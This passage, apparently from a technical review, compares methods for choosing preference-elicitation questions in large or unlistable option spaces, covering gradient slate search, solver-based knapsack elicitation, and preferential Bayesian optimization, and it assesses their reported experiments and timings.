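Query iteration took a hundredth of a second for 506 items, but each of its steps scans the whole catalogue once per possible answer. With a million items and 50 attributes, one step for a question with two options takes 2 × 50 × 10⁶ = 10⁸ multiplications. The search is also local, so it needs several starting slates. Five steps from each of ten starting slates take 5 × 10⁹ multiplications per question.

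Vendrov and colleagues designed a search that can leave the catalogue alone until the end. They treat the k items on the slate as free vectors, lists of d numbers that need not match any real item. A second set of k vectors stands for the recommendations that would follow each pick. If xᵢ is the i-th item shown, yᵢ is the recommendation after the person picks it, and w₁ to w_m are the particles, the quantity to maximise is

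value = (1/m) Σ Σ P(xᵢ | S, wⱼ) × u(yᵢ; wⱼ), summing over the m particles and the k items on the slate

A slate's expected posterior utility (EPU) is the highest value this function takes over all choices of real items for the yᵢ. Under the logistic response model the function is smooth, so the program can compute its gradient, the rate at which its value changes with each number in each vector. The program moves all the numbers a small step in the direction of steepest increase and repeats. Whatever the size of the catalogue, one evaluation with 100 particles, a slate of two and 50 attributes takes about 10,000 multiplications per set of vectors, and the gradient takes a few times more.

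The flats example from the first section shows the process on a small scale. Space-first and commute-first tenants are equally likely, γ is 2, and the same two vectors serve as slate and recommendations. The vectors start at (2.3, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.3), both close to the compromise flat C, so a tenant's choice between them is almost random, and the value is 2.205. Moving the vectors apart lets each type of tenant choose something more suitable, which raises the value. Longer vectors also give more utility, so the program must cap their length, here at the length of flat A. The vectors end at about (3.07, 0.76) and (0.76, 3.07), with a value of 2.388.

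No listed flat has those attributes, so the program has to replace each vector with a real item. Vendrov and colleagues use one step of query iteration, which replaces each vector with the item the program would recommend if the person picked that vector. They warn that choosing the nearest real item instead can turn an informative invented pair into two real items that differ only in some irrelevant attribute. Here, someone who picks the first vector is space-first with probability 0.91, so the scan returns flat A, and for the second vector it returns flat B. If both vectors lead to the same item, the program uses the next best item for the second.

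The four versions of the method differ mainly in how often they consult the catalogue during the climb:

| Version | Recommendation assumed after each pick | Catalogue scans |
|---|---|---|
| Free (ContFree) | The same free vector that the person picked | At the end only |
| Regularised (ContReg) | The same, with a penalty for distance from the nearest real item | Every step |
| Exact (ContDeepRetr) | The best real item | Every step |
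| Alternating (ContAlter) | The best real item, updated from time to time | Occasionally |

The free version relies on the equivalence theorem, because using one set of vectors for both purposes amounts to searching for the best shortlist. The regularised and exact versions lose much of the speed advantage, and Vendrov and colleagues did not run them on their largest dataset.

The starting point matters because the value has many local peaks. If both vectors in the flats example start at the same point on the line where space equals closeness, both answers are equally likely and the forces that would separate the vectors cancel, so they never move apart. Vendrov and colleagues tried three kinds of start: random vectors, "balanced" slates that divide the particles into k groups of about equal weight, and the best real items for k randomly drawn particles. They generally ran ten starts and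 kept the best result.

### Answers needed for invented items, films and books

The first test used 100 particles and 5,000 invented items with ten attributes each, all drawn from normal distributions. Over 20 trials, regret averaged 10.45 before any questions. The alternating version reduced it to 1.0 after five pairwise answers, and the other gradient versions performed similarly. Greedy search and query iteration took seven answers, as did a much simpler rule that draws two particles at random and shows the best item for each.

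The artificial users in this test were very reliable. According to the appendix, Vendrov and colleagues used τ = 0.1 for evaluation, which is γ = 10. At that setting, a user errs more than 1% of the time only when two items differ in utility by less than 0.46, which is small compared with the starting regret of 10.45. During the search, the program used γ = 50, which is closer to the noiseless case where the equivalence theorem is exact.

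The second test used ten-dimensional embeddings learned from MovieLens 100K, a set of real film ratings, as the attributes of 1,682 films and the weights of 943 users. Average regret over 100 trials started just below 0.3. The table gives the number of pairwise answers needed to reduce it to 0.03.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Best films for two random particles | 5 |
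| Alternating gradient method | 6 |
| Query iteration | 6 |
| Greedy search | 6 |
| Every pair, by EVOI | 6 |
| Every pair among the five films with the highest expected utility | 9 |

With slates of five, the better methods needed only three or four answers. This roughly halves the number of questions, which is close to the reduction expected from the counting bound.

The gradient method therefore only matched the older methods on films. The rule that used no optimisation needed the fewest answers, and it scans the catalogue once for each item on the slate. The difference of one answer is small, but it makes a computationally intensive search harder to justify.

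The third dataset came from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Each trial drew 200,000 books with 50-dimensional embeddings and 100 users. The starting slate made a large difference. From balanced starts, the gradient methods reached a regret of 0.1 after five answers, which was higher than that of the other methods. Vendrov and colleagues suspect that the books form clusters or other structure in the 50 dimensions that dividing the particles evenly does not reflect. The gradient methods' regret became competitive only when the climb began from the best books for randomly drawn particles. Asking about randomly selected books worked much worse, probably because most pairs of books differ too little for the answer to be informative. On the first question, the gradient methods had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods.

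Noise mattered more for books than for the invented items because many of the relevant differences in utility were small. The evaluation again used γ = 10, which means that a user choosing between two books whose utilities differ by 0.1 would pick the worse one 27% of the time.

### Time per question at a million items

Vendrov and colleagues measured how long it took to choose one question on a 12-core workstation, using the Goodreads embeddings:

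| Method | 200,000 items, 100 particles, pairs | 1 million items, 100 particles, pairs | 1 million items, 500 particles, pairs | 1 million items, 500 particles, slates of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.14 s | 0.77 s | 4.26 s | 17.62 s |
| Alternating gradient | 2.24 s | 2.54 s | 2.96 s | 3.14 s |
| Free gradient | 0.78 s | 0.85 s | 0.94 s | 1.00 s |

Searching every pair took more than a day even with the 1,682 films. The greedy times agree well with the step count given earlier, N × k² × m, at a billion steps per second. For a million items and 500 particles, that formula predicts 2 seconds for pairs and 12.5 seconds for slates of five. In all four columns, the measured time is between 1.4 and 2.1 times the prediction.

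The gradient methods were faster only in the last two columns. With 100 particles, greedy search was faster than both of them, even for a million items. Greedy search does a computation for every combination of item and particle, so it slows down most when the catalogue is large and the belief has many particles. The gradient methods process the particles during the climb and the items in separate scans, so their computation doesn't grow with the product of the two.

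The table has no times for query iteration, although the method needed no more answers than greedy search on the invented items and the films. Vendrov and colleagues ruled it out as unable to scale, but their timings suggest that it may scale better than they thought. Adding 800,000 books lengthened the free method by 0.07 seconds, which is the extra time for its final scan, or for ten such scans if each start had its own. At that rate, query iteration with five steps from each of ten starts would take between about 0.4 and 4.4 seconds for a million books, in the same range as the gradient methods.

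Vendrov and colleagues measured regret on 200,000 books and used the million-book tests only to measure speed. The timed runs also used balanced starts, which gave higher regret on the same data. Better starts need a scan for each sampled particle, which would add somewhat to the times. The experiments therefore show that a program can choose a question from a million items in a few seconds, but not how good its recommendations would be with that many items.

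The hardware is also dated. Most of the computation in greedy search goes into finding the utility of each item for each particle, which takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications for a million books and 500 particles. A current graphics processor can do more than ten trillion multiplications a second, so the 4.26 seconds would probably shrink to a small fraction of a second. Greedy search now becomes too slow only with catalogues well beyond a million items.

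### Questions about a few attributes

Comparing two cars with dozens of features each can tire a buyer, and people cannot compare two films they haven't seen. Vendrov and colleagues also designed partial comparisons, such as "comedy or drama, all else being equal?" When utility is linear, attributes that two items share add the same amount to both utilities and cancel out, so the program can use the same logistic response model and sum each utility over only the named attributes.

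Choosing the attributes is a new search problem. With 100 attributes, there are 4,950 ways to contrast one attribute with another, about 12 million ways to contrast two with two, and 13 billion for three with three. The gradient method lets each attribute vary between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values to increase the EVOI, with a penalty on every option that does not have exactly p attributes near 1 and the rest near 0. The penalty starts small and grows by 10% at each of 100 steps, ending about 14,000 times stronger. This lets the program explore mixtures of attributes before the penalty forces the values towards 0 or 1. It then sets the p highest values to 1 and the others to 0.

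The test used 10,307 films, each scored on the 100 most common tags, such as "action" or "based on a book". The belief consisted of 100,000 users' weights, and the program ran 100 restarts. With one tag per option and small slates, the gradient method beat a greedy search over tags and came close to the best possible question. Vendrov and colleagues could compute that best question only for slates of up to four. With larger slates and several tags per option, greedy search did better. They report only the EVOI of the first question, so the number of partial comparisons needed for a good recommendation remains unknown.

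This experiment also provides a rare test of the linear model itself. On ratings held back from training, the fitted weights ranked a film that a real user had rated highly above a film drawn from other users' ratings 73% of the time, compared with 54% for ranking by popularity. The weights clearly captured something about taste, but they misranked about a quarter of the pairs, and an artificial user built from them departs from them only through random error. Vendrov and colleagues also noticed a problem with wording, since one of the program's most informative tags was "predictable", a word that people who enjoy such films would probably not use.

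### Evidence on looking only one question ahead

An exhaustive search over every pair finds the question with the highest EVOI, so its performance over a whole run shows how well one-step choice works with unlimited computing time. On the film data, it reduced regret the most over the first two answers but needed six answers to reach a regret of 0.03, the same number as query iteration and greedy search. On the invented items, it had the lowest regret only for the first few questions.

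Restricting the search to the five films with the highest expected utility failed more clearly. The first question had an EVOI of 0.084, as high as any other reported method's, but this rule took nine answers to reach the target. This is probably because the current favourites tend to be similar. Asking about them brings an immediate gain by identifying the best of a similar group, but it reveals little about whether the person would prefer something quite different.

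The first question's EVOI also did not predict how the methods ranked on the invented items. Query iteration's first question had a higher EVOI (3.325) than the alternating gradient method's (3.266), but the alternating method needed two fewer answers to reduce regret to 1.0.

Viappiani and Boutilier saw the same pattern in their separate experiments on minimax regret, which judges recommendations by the worst case. On the 81 invented items, asking about the pair that was best one step ahead worked well until about the 20th question, after which query iteration overtook it. With products assembled from 15 yes-or-no features, it led for about 30 questions before methods that needed less computation overtook it. They suggest that the dense set of 81 items produced many ties, leaving the exact method no basis for choosing among the tied questions.

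Together, these runs are good evidence that an exact one-step search isn't worth the extra computation, since rough searches with some randomness make at least as much progress. They are weaker evidence for planning ahead, because none of the programs did so. Wang and colleagues' tree search does plan ahead, but they tested it on at most ten items and did not measure regret. In a large catalogue, planning the sequence of questions could save one answer or several.

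### Why so few answers were enough

Five or six answers may have been enough for thousands of films more because of how the program represented its belief about the user's tastes than because of the elicitation method. In the largest tests, the program represented all possible tastes with 100 to 500 particles. If the artificial user is one of 100 particles, seven error-free pairwise answers can identify which one, and therefore the best item, whether the catalogue holds a thousand items or a billion. For 943 particles, ten pairwise answers are enough, or five picks from slates of five. Cutting regret to a tenth should take fewer answers than identifying the particle, and the simulations needed five to seven pairwise answers or three to four picks from slates of five.

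How much these results show therefore depends on whether the true users were among the particles. Vendrov and colleagues state that they drew the true users from "some prior", and their appendix lists learning rates and values of τ but doesn't give this detail. An overlap is likely in the film test, since the dataset has 943 users and each trial used 943 user embeddings as particles. The results are more impressive if there was no overlap, because the task was then harder than picking a known person from a list.

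For a rough comparison, Viappiani and Boutilier used 50,000 particles and redrew them as the answers came in, so their program could not simply match the user to a short list. It needed 10 to 15 pairwise answers for only 187 rentals. Their target was to find the single best flat, which is stricter than cutting regret to a tenth of its initial level. The difference therefore cannot be attributed to the particles alone, but it suggests that the number of answers can depend more on how detailed the belief is than on the size of the catalogue.

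A better test of scale would keep the true users out of the particle set and increase only N. The three datasets above differ in their attributes, noise and utility scales as well as in size, so comparing them cannot show how the number of answers needed grows with the size of the catalogue.

### Later tests and uses of the method

*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, including Boutilier, 2023) later corrected part of this. It used 27,000 films with 50-dimensional embeddings. Its 16 test users were real people who had each rated at least 50 films, and the embeddings fitted to those ratings served as their true weights. The program started with a general prior centred on the average user and repeatedly drew new particles as answers arrived. The users' answers were still simulated using the assumed response model.

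Each question showed five films, and some also asked whether the user wanted more or less of a quality such as "funny". The researchers also ran 20-question interviews in a simulated catalogue of 10,000 items. Searching for a good question improved the ranking of recommendations by 10% to 15% over greedy search and over the random-particle rule, which shows the best items for randomly drawn weights, although both did well early on. The random-particle rule was the best in the film results of Vendrov and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this result. It may have done worse here partly because Biyik and colleagues combined it with a randomly chosen quality to ask about. EVOI also led to better recommendations than two information-based measures at every stage of the interview.

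Surprisingly, completely random questions beat both greedy search and the random-particle rule in the simulated catalogue, and they also did well on the real films. Biyik and colleagues suggest that when the prior is far from the user's true weights, five random films at least cover a wide range. They also suspect that none of their searches found slates much better than random ones.

The settings of their gradient method support that suspicion. It started from the best of 20 random slates and took only two steps. In the simpler of its two forms, each step was a thousandth of the gradient, so the slate can hardly have moved. The results for this form therefore reflect the choice among 20 random slates more than the gradient steps.

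Their formula for EVOI does remove the catalogue from the calculation entirely. It assumes that, for any average weights w̄, some item points in exactly the same direction and is as long as the longest item in the catalogue:

highest expected utility ≈ (length of w̄) × (length of the longest item)

The assumption is optimistic in 50 dimensions. If 27,000 films were spread evenly over all directions, the best match for a given taste would typically provide only about half of this utility. This shortfall would not affect which question ranks first if it were the same for every taste. But real films cluster, so the shortfall can differ between tastes, and the formula may favour questions about tastes that no film in the catalogue matches well.

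Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) later used this formula with gradient search in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* to choose questions for artificial users built from 25 million film ratings. A language model then rewrote the exchanges as natural conversation, producing 100,000 dialogues for training other systems. This shows that the method takes little enough computation to run on a large scale. Human raters judged some of the dialogues for naturalness and consistency, but Ryu and colleagues did not compare the regret of different ways to choose questions.

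Two systems from 2026 are designed to learn more from each interview. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) argues that pairwise methods, including the one by Vendrov and colleagues, need too many rounds because each answer gives so little information. Its automated investment adviser therefore combines pairwise choices with questions about rules, questions about which of two goals matters more, and free-text answers. In simulations, it had lower regret in the early rounds than previous systems, but mixing question types made its later recommendations less stable.

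GUIDE still represents the investor's weights with 200 particles by default, and it chooses questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the portfolio ranking. In a long catalogue, hardly any two particles would rank every item identically, so uncertainty about the ranking would be nearly the same as uncertainty about which of the 200 particles is right, which is at most 7.6 bits however many items there are.

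Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, tested the other system, which uses pairwise elicitation, on rental listings from two large European cities. Compressing the listings' many features into a smaller learned representation made the final predictions of which of two flats a user would prefer 12% more accurate. They also had a language model interview the user first. Letting the model set the weights directly gave worse results than using a fixed prior for everyone, but using its output to build a probability distribution over the weights improved pairwise accuracy by 25%.

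## Simulations in which the options cannot be listed

Almost every search described so far goes through a list of items at least once. A courier with 20 stops could visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and going through them at a billion per second would take 77 years. A machine with continuously adjustable settings has infinitely many configurations. Even a coarse grid of ten values per setting has 10 million points for seven settings and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

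The program uses the list to find the recommendation and the next slate. It can find both without a list if another procedure returns the best item for a given belief. That procedure can be a solver when the options are combinations, or gradient ascent on a smooth estimate of the person's utility when they are continuous settings.

### A solver in place of the list

Suppose a traveller is packing from 100 objects under a weight limit. An item is now a whole packed bag, and each object adds a known amount to each of the bag's attributes, such as comfort or safety. With linear utility,

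u(x; w) = Σ xᵢ (w₁aᵢ₁ + w₂aᵢ₂ + … + w_d aᵢ_d), summing over the objects

Here xᵢ is 1 if object i is packed and 0 if not, and aᵢ₁ is the amount object i adds to attribute 1. Once the weights are fixed, the bracket is a single number for each object, and the task is to pack the objects with the highest total that fit within the limit.

An integer programming solver can do this without trying every bag. It first solves an easier problem that allows fractions of objects, which gives an upper limit on the utility of any bag of whole objects. It then splits the problem according to whether a particular object goes in, and drops any branch whose upper limit is below the utility of the best bag found so far. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of objects, but solvers often finish quickly.

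Because expected utility depends only on the average weights, the program can find its recommendation with one call to the solver. Query iteration would also work, since each step only needs to find the best item after each possible answer, and a query with two options takes two calls.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, used a solver with a different rule, based on regret. For two items x and y, they compute the average loss from recommending x when y was available:

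loss(x, y) = average over w of max(0, u(y; w) − u(x; w))

The program recommends the item whose average loss against its worst challenger is smallest, and asks the person to choose between that item and the challenger. In the first flats example, C loses 0.15 on average against either A or B, while A loses 0.5 against B, so the program would recommend C and ask the person to compare it with A or B. The question about C and A has an EVOI of 0.03 by the earlier calculation, compared with 0.18 for A and B. The rule suits a solver because it avoids the choice probabilities in EVOI, which are not linear, but it can miss a much better question.

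Finding the worst challenger to a given bag is a single solver problem, with an extra yes-or-no variable for each sampled weighting to record whether the challenger beats the bag. Finding the best recommendation is harder, because it has to hold up against every possible bag. The program builds up the challengers gradually:

1. Draw 100 weightings from the current belief and group them into 20 clusters.
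2. Find the best bag for the centre of each cluster. These bags form the first set of challengers.
3. Find the bag with the smallest worst-case loss against that set.
4. Search all feasible bags for that bag's worst challenger. If it is already in the set, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 3.

When the search stops, the answer is exact for those 20 weightings, because adding more challengers cannot reduce a bag's worst-case loss and the worst challenger is already in the set.

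Bourdache and colleagues represent the belief about the weights as a normal distribution. They assume that the person perceives the difference in utility between two bags with a normally distributed error and picks the bag that seems better. The choice reveals only the sign of the perceived difference, so the program alternates between drawing plausible values for that difference and updating the weights as if it had observed those values. It treats the result as a normal distribution, although the exact posterior is the skewed normal distribution described earlier.

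The interview ends when the smallest worst-case loss stops falling. The tests also had a limit of 15 questions.

### Results on knapsacks

The main test used 50 random packing problems, each with 100 objects and five attributes. Each problem allowed about 2⁹⁹ (6 × 10²⁹) bags. For several million of these bags, no other bag was at least as good on every attribute and better on one. Choosing a question took about four seconds on a desktop computer.

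Bourdache and colleagues scored each final recommendation by its utility as a fraction of the best possible. The average was at least 0.98 when the simulated users made no mistakes or erred on 16% of questions, and at least 0.96 when they erred on 24%. High scores are easy to reach in these problems. Given how the researchers generated the objects, a bag packed as if all five attributes mattered equally would already score about 0.9, so the questions removed roughly 60% to 80% of the initial regret.

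The comparison with a non-Bayesian method is more convincing. That method eliminates every weighting that contradicts an answer. When 24% of the answers were wrong, it scored 0.9 or less on three-quarters of the problems, no better than asking no questions. The Bayesian program scored at least 0.95 on three-quarters of the problems from the sixth question onwards.

A second test assigned 50 people to five shared resources. With noisy answers, scores were as low as about 0.86 from the fourth question on. Each question took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds of computing.

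The program needed few answers because only five weights were unknown, which is consistent with the lower bound proved by Zilberstein and colleagues. Each artificial user cared about exactly one attribute. The program was not given this information, but the tests still covered only five kinds of user, none of whom made trade-offs.

Linear utility is restrictive here because a sum over separate objects cannot represent that a tent may be worth little without a sleeping bag. A solver can handle such dependencies if the program adds an attribute for "both packed", but 100 objects form 4,950 pairs, and each such attribute adds another unknown weight.

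### Preparing the candidates in advance

Four seconds is tolerable, but some problems are much harder for a solver than packing. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) avoids using the solver during the interview. Before the interview starts, the program generates a pool of 10,000 random candidates, from which it chooses its questions. The candidates may break some of the constraints as long as a person can still judge them. For example, a question may include a delivery route that collects too little revenue, but not a route in two disconnected pieces. The program calls the solver only at the end, to build the recommendation.

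The main comparison was with the Choice Perceptron, an older method that calls a solver twice per question. It shows the best combination under its current weights and a second one that is good but different.

| Task | Choice Perceptron, time per question | Pool, time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring a computer | 0.54 s | 0.004 s |
| Route with 10 possible stops | 0.24 s | 0.001 s |
| Route with 20 possible stops | 52.2 s | 0.004 s |
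| Route with 100 possible stops | over 300 s | 0.050 s |

Generating the pool took less than 20 minutes for the largest problem, before any user was involved.

The program keeps 25 sets of weights in place of a posterior. It starts each set from different random values and refits it to all the answers by maximum likelihood under the logistic model. When the sets give a candidate different utilities, the program treats that candidate's utility as uncertain. This is quick, but the spread in utilities is not guaranteed to match the uncertainty that remains after the answers. Each question pairs two candidates that score well on a mixture of average utility and spread. The emphasis shifts from spread to average utility as the interview goes on.

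The two candidates come from different clusters of the pool. Without clustering, 98.3% of the pairs were of similar routes, and the final regret on 10-stop routes was 13.5% of the best possible utility, compared with 0.5% with clustering.

With clustering, the program needed about 20 answers to bring regret below 10% on those routes, while the Choice Perceptron needed 66. For computers, the program needed 50 and the Choice Perceptron 51. After 100 answers, the program's regret was 0.5% for routes and 2.2% for computers, compared with 2.7% and 6.6% for the Choice Perceptron. For routes with 100 stops, Defresne and colleagues report only the computing time.

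The routing users, however, all had similar preferences, because their weights came from a distribution so concentrated that each of the five was close to one-fifth. A route planned with equal weights might have suited most of them without any questions. The computer task is the better test because its users ignored most of the attributes.

In later work from the same group, *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) learn which explanations of a Sudoku step people find easy to follow. An explanation is a combination of filled cells and rules that together force the next number. A longer explanation can be clearer. In one example, an explanation with eight cells and one rule is easier to follow than another with four cells and three rules.

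Their program also calls a solver for each question, and they keep utility linear because solvers often cannot handle anything else. They found that the second explanation was often no better than the first on any attribute, which made the answer obvious. Their version requires the second explanation to be better on at least one attribute, and favours differences on attributes that seem important or that earlier questions have seldom tested. This version produced better explanations than the Choice Perceptron, both with artificial users and in a test with real people. Foschini and colleagues say the Bayesian method of 2020 requires a lot of computation, and neither of these later systems computes a posterior.

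### Continuous settings and the expected utility of the best option

Machine settings, animation controls and recipes vary continuously, and utility is rarely linear in them. For example, more speed may be better up to a point and worse beyond it. Preferential Bayesian optimization handles this with the Gaussian process described earlier, which assumes only that similar settings have similar utilities. The program fits the Gaussian process to the answers so far, uses some rule to choose a pair (or a larger slate) to show the person, adds their pick to the data, and repeats.

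Astudillo and colleagues choose the slate with a rule they call the expected utility of the best option, or qEUBO:

qEUBO(S) = average of max { u(x₁), u(x₂), …, u(x_k) } over the current belief

This is the noiseless version of the expected utility of selection (EUS), because a person who never errs picks the best item on the slate. The only difference is that the program searches a continuous space instead of a catalogue.

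For a pair, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two expected utilities and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Then

qEUBO = μ₁Φ(r) + μ₂Φ(−r) + sφ(r), where r = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that value. When the two expected utilities are equal, the formula simplifies to μ + 0.4s. Two settings with an expected utility of 5.0 each and s = 1 are worth 5.40 as a pair. Two settings that are similar to each other, with an expected utility of 5.2 each but s = 0.1, are worth only 5.24, so the program asks about the first pair.

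The formula is smooth, so the program can improve both settings by following the gradient from several starting points. This resembles the free-vector method of Vendrov and colleagues, but the program can skip their final scan because every point in the space is a setting the machine could use.

The tests covered six problems with four to seven dimensions. Some were standard mathematical functions, and others came from real data, including people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. Each run began with four random questions per dimension, followed by 150 chosen ones, so a seven-dimensional problem took 178 questions. When each question offered two options, qEUBO had the lowest regret on five of the six problems, and choosing a question took 7 to 12 seconds. Regret fell faster with four options per question than with two, and going from four to six helped less.

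Astudillo and colleagues also explain why expected improvement, a popular rule for trials that produce numerical scores, can fail with comparisons. The rule looks for settings likely to beat the best one so far. If that setting's utility is already well known, the rule leaves it out of the next question. This makes sense when each trial produces a score, but if the program only compares new settings with one another, it never finds out whether any of them beats the old one. They prove that, in some cases, regret under this rule never falls below a fixed positive amount. They also prove that regret under qEUBO falls faster than 1/n after n questions, provided that each question compares two items, the number of items is finite and some technical conditions hold.

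### The exact value of a noisy comparison

qEUBO ignores mistakes when it values a question. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, include them. The knowledge gradient is another name for EVOI, and researchers had thought it intractable here, because a single pick turns the bell-shaped belief into something else. Wu and Gardner show that the new averages have a simple formula when people's errors are normally distributed.

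Picking x₁ over x₂ means that the difference in their utilities plus a random error was positive. The difference and the error are both normal, so the program needs only the average of a normal variable given that a related one is positive, which is a textbook result. With an error of standard deviation 1, the expected utility of any setting x after the pick is

μ(x) + [φ(t)/Φ(t)] × C(x) / √(s² + 1), where t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(s² + 1)

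C(x) is the covariance between the utility of x and the difference u(x₁) − u(x₂). After an answer, estimated utility rises for settings that resemble the chosen one and falls for settings that resemble the rejected one, including settings the person has never seen. To choose a question, the program adjusts four settings at once: the two it will show and the one it would recommend after each possible answer.

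Errors in the answers greatly reduce the expected gain from close pairs. In the earlier example, a pair with s = 1 is expected to add 0.40 to the utility of the setting the person picks if answers are perfect, and 0.28 if they contain errors of standard deviation 1. For the pair with s = 0.1, the expected gain drops from 0.04 to 0.004.

The formula is exact for one question ahead, but it starts from an approximation of the current belief. Wu and Gardner tested it on six functions with two to seven dimensions, using four initial comparisons per dimension and then 100 chosen ones. They set the noise so that artificial users misjudged either 10% or 30% of pairs among the best 1% of settings. At 10%, the exact rule did best on all but one function, and at 30% it was competitive throughout. Expected improvement, with no adjustment for comparisons, was competitive with both this rule and qEUBO.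 The failure that Astudillo and colleagues proved possible therefore did not dominate these runs.

The exact rule did worse than qEUBO in a case study with two settings and perfectly reliable answers. After 50 questions, its recommendation fell short of the best utility by 0.0191, compared with 0.0182 for qEUBO. Both had found the right region. qEUBO then compared settings very close to its estimated best, while the exact rule placed its pairs on either side to infer the peak from the slope between them. The program was still set to assume errors of standard deviation 1, so it treated close comparisons as nearly uninformative when they were perfectly informative. The difference is tiny, and Wu and Gardner attribute it to the wrong noise level rather than to the rule.

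Each of these runs used over a hundred questions, more than most people would answer. Real tuning sessions have been much shorter, but with fewer settings. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), three lab members tuned two timings that control a small drone's backflip. Each made 15 trials from the same starting point, and they ended with different flips, one small, one round and one fast.

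The program lets people report a failed trial, which it records as worse than every successful one. In simulations that compared each new setting with the best so far, this reduced failures from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial. Comparing against the best so far also did slightly better than testing two new settings each time, and it needs only one new trial per question.

### Staying close to a good starting point

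As described earlier, Gaussian processes have trouble with many settings because hardly any two points are similar. The regret bound for smooth utilities also weakens. One response is to search only part of the space.

Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, adapt three local methods to comparisons:

- **GIPBO** makes d comparisons near the current setting, estimates the direction in which utility rises fastest, and takes a step that way.
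- **PrefSQP** also estimates how the slope changes, which tells it how far to go as well as in which direction.
- **TuRPBO** searches inside a box around the best setting so far. The box grows after a run of wins and shrinks after a run of losses.

Each test used ten comparisons per dimension. The tests covered random functions with 8 to 96 dimensions, standard test functions with 6 to 64, and two simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 control parameters. The local methods did best when there were many dimensions and utility changed sharply over short distances. TuRPBO was the most reliable overall and found the best final controllers for both robots. On very smooth functions, searching the whole space worked at least as well, and local methods that started from only two random points could get stuck on a poor peak.

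The robot results depended on starting from a reasonable controller. Each run first tried 5d random controllers and began from the best one. Without this step, the purely local methods were less reliable.

Computing time was manageable. In 64 dimensions, PrefSQP and TuRPBO took about 50 minutes for a run of 640 comparisons, or about five seconds per comparison, while qEUBO took about 80 minutes. GIPBO took over four hours in 32 dimensions when it chose comparisons carefully, although a version that picks nearby points at random took 12 seconds.

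Local search makes a hundred dimensions feasible when a computer can simulate the comparisons, but it still requires too many answers from a person. The larger robot needed 1,020 comparisons after its 510 random trials, whereas nearly half the participants in the heart transplant study gave up after an average of eight. Menn and colleagues used only simulated judges, so fatigue did not limit the number of comparisons.

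### Compressing the attributes of homes

In their housing study, Eichelbeck and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using an autoencoder to reduce the number of dimensions before the interview. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, one that compresses each listing into a few numbers and one that reconstructs the listing from them. For Madrid, the researchers compressed 12 attributes, such as price, floor area and distance to the metro, into six numbers. The program then runs preferential Bayesian optimization with qEUBO on those six numbers and translates each pair it selects back into descriptions of homes, so the homes in its questions are invented.

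The 94,815 Madrid listings are clearly homes for sale, with an average price of €396,110, although the researchers describe both datasets as rentals. Only the 1,561 Munich listings are rentals.

All the users were simulated. Half were language models playing one of four characters, such as a student on a tight budget, and half were linear utility functions with random errors. After five artificial comparisons generated from the prior, each user answered 25 questions. The program then predicted how the user would rank 50 real listings.

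| Madrid, language-model users | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 attributes, fixed prior | 0.539 | 0.622 |
| Six compressed numbers, fixed prior | 0.605 | 0.685 |
| Six numbers, weights set by a language model | 0.488 | 0.573 |
| Six numbers, weights drawn from a language model's ranking | 0.613 | 0.706 |

Guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so even the best version learned only a modest amount from 25 answers. Most of the improvement came from compression. The reported 25% gain from the ranking-based prior is relative to a version that let the language model set the weights directly and did slightly worse than chance. Compared with a fixed prior, the gain is 0.008, well within the margin of error.

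Compression helped less consistently at the top of the list, the part that matters most for a recommendation. It lowered the top-ten score for the linear users in Madrid from 0.658 to 0.584. For the language-model users in Munich, the full system scored lower than the uncompressed one (0.651 against 0.697).

The prior is supposed to come from an interview in which a language model asks up to five questions, but in the tests the model read a description of the character instead. It returned limits, such as a maximum price, and ranked the attributes by importance. The program then drew each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a wider spread for attributes that ranked higher or varied more. As the formula is written, a high rank for price makes a large weight more likely but leaves its sign to chance, so the program may start with a weight that favours higher prices. Any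 advantage over the fixed prior may come from the price and size limits, which the fixed prior did not have, rather than from the ranking.

An autoencoder learns to reproduce listings, not to preserve what people care about. If only a few homes have a garden, dropping that detail barely affects the average reconstruction, but a garden may determine which home one buyer chooses. Eichelbeck and colleagues treat the lost information as extra random error in the user's answers. That is reasonable if the errors are small and vary from home to home, but the effect of a missing attribute doesn't average out over many questions as random error does. If two homes have the same six numbers, no further answers can distinguish them. The reconstruction was also least accurate for unusual homes, so the lost information could affect people with unusual tastes the most.

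### The structure each method needs

Each method works because something about the problem lets it ignore most of the options.

| Options | What replaces the scan | What makes this possible | Answers used in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed bags | A solver | Linear utility, five weights | Up to 15 |
| Routes and computers | A prepared pool, with a solver at the end | Linear utility | 20 to 50 for 10% regret |
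| Two to seven settings | A gradient climb on a Gaussian process | Smooth utility | 108 to 178 |
| Up to 102 settings | A search near the current best | A good starting point | 10 per setting |
| Homes with 12 attributes | A Gaussian process on six numbers | Attributes that largely predict one another | 25 |

Linear utility is the strongest of these assumptions and reduces the number of answers needed the most. A solver can search 10²⁹ bags in seconds, and the person's answers only have to reveal five weights. Assuming smoothness allows for more kinds of taste but requires over a hundred answers for a handful of settings. Local search extends this approach to many more settings but doesn't guarantee finding the best option. Compression kept the interview to 25 questions, but the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

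## Studies of how people choose, and what follows when the choice model is wrong

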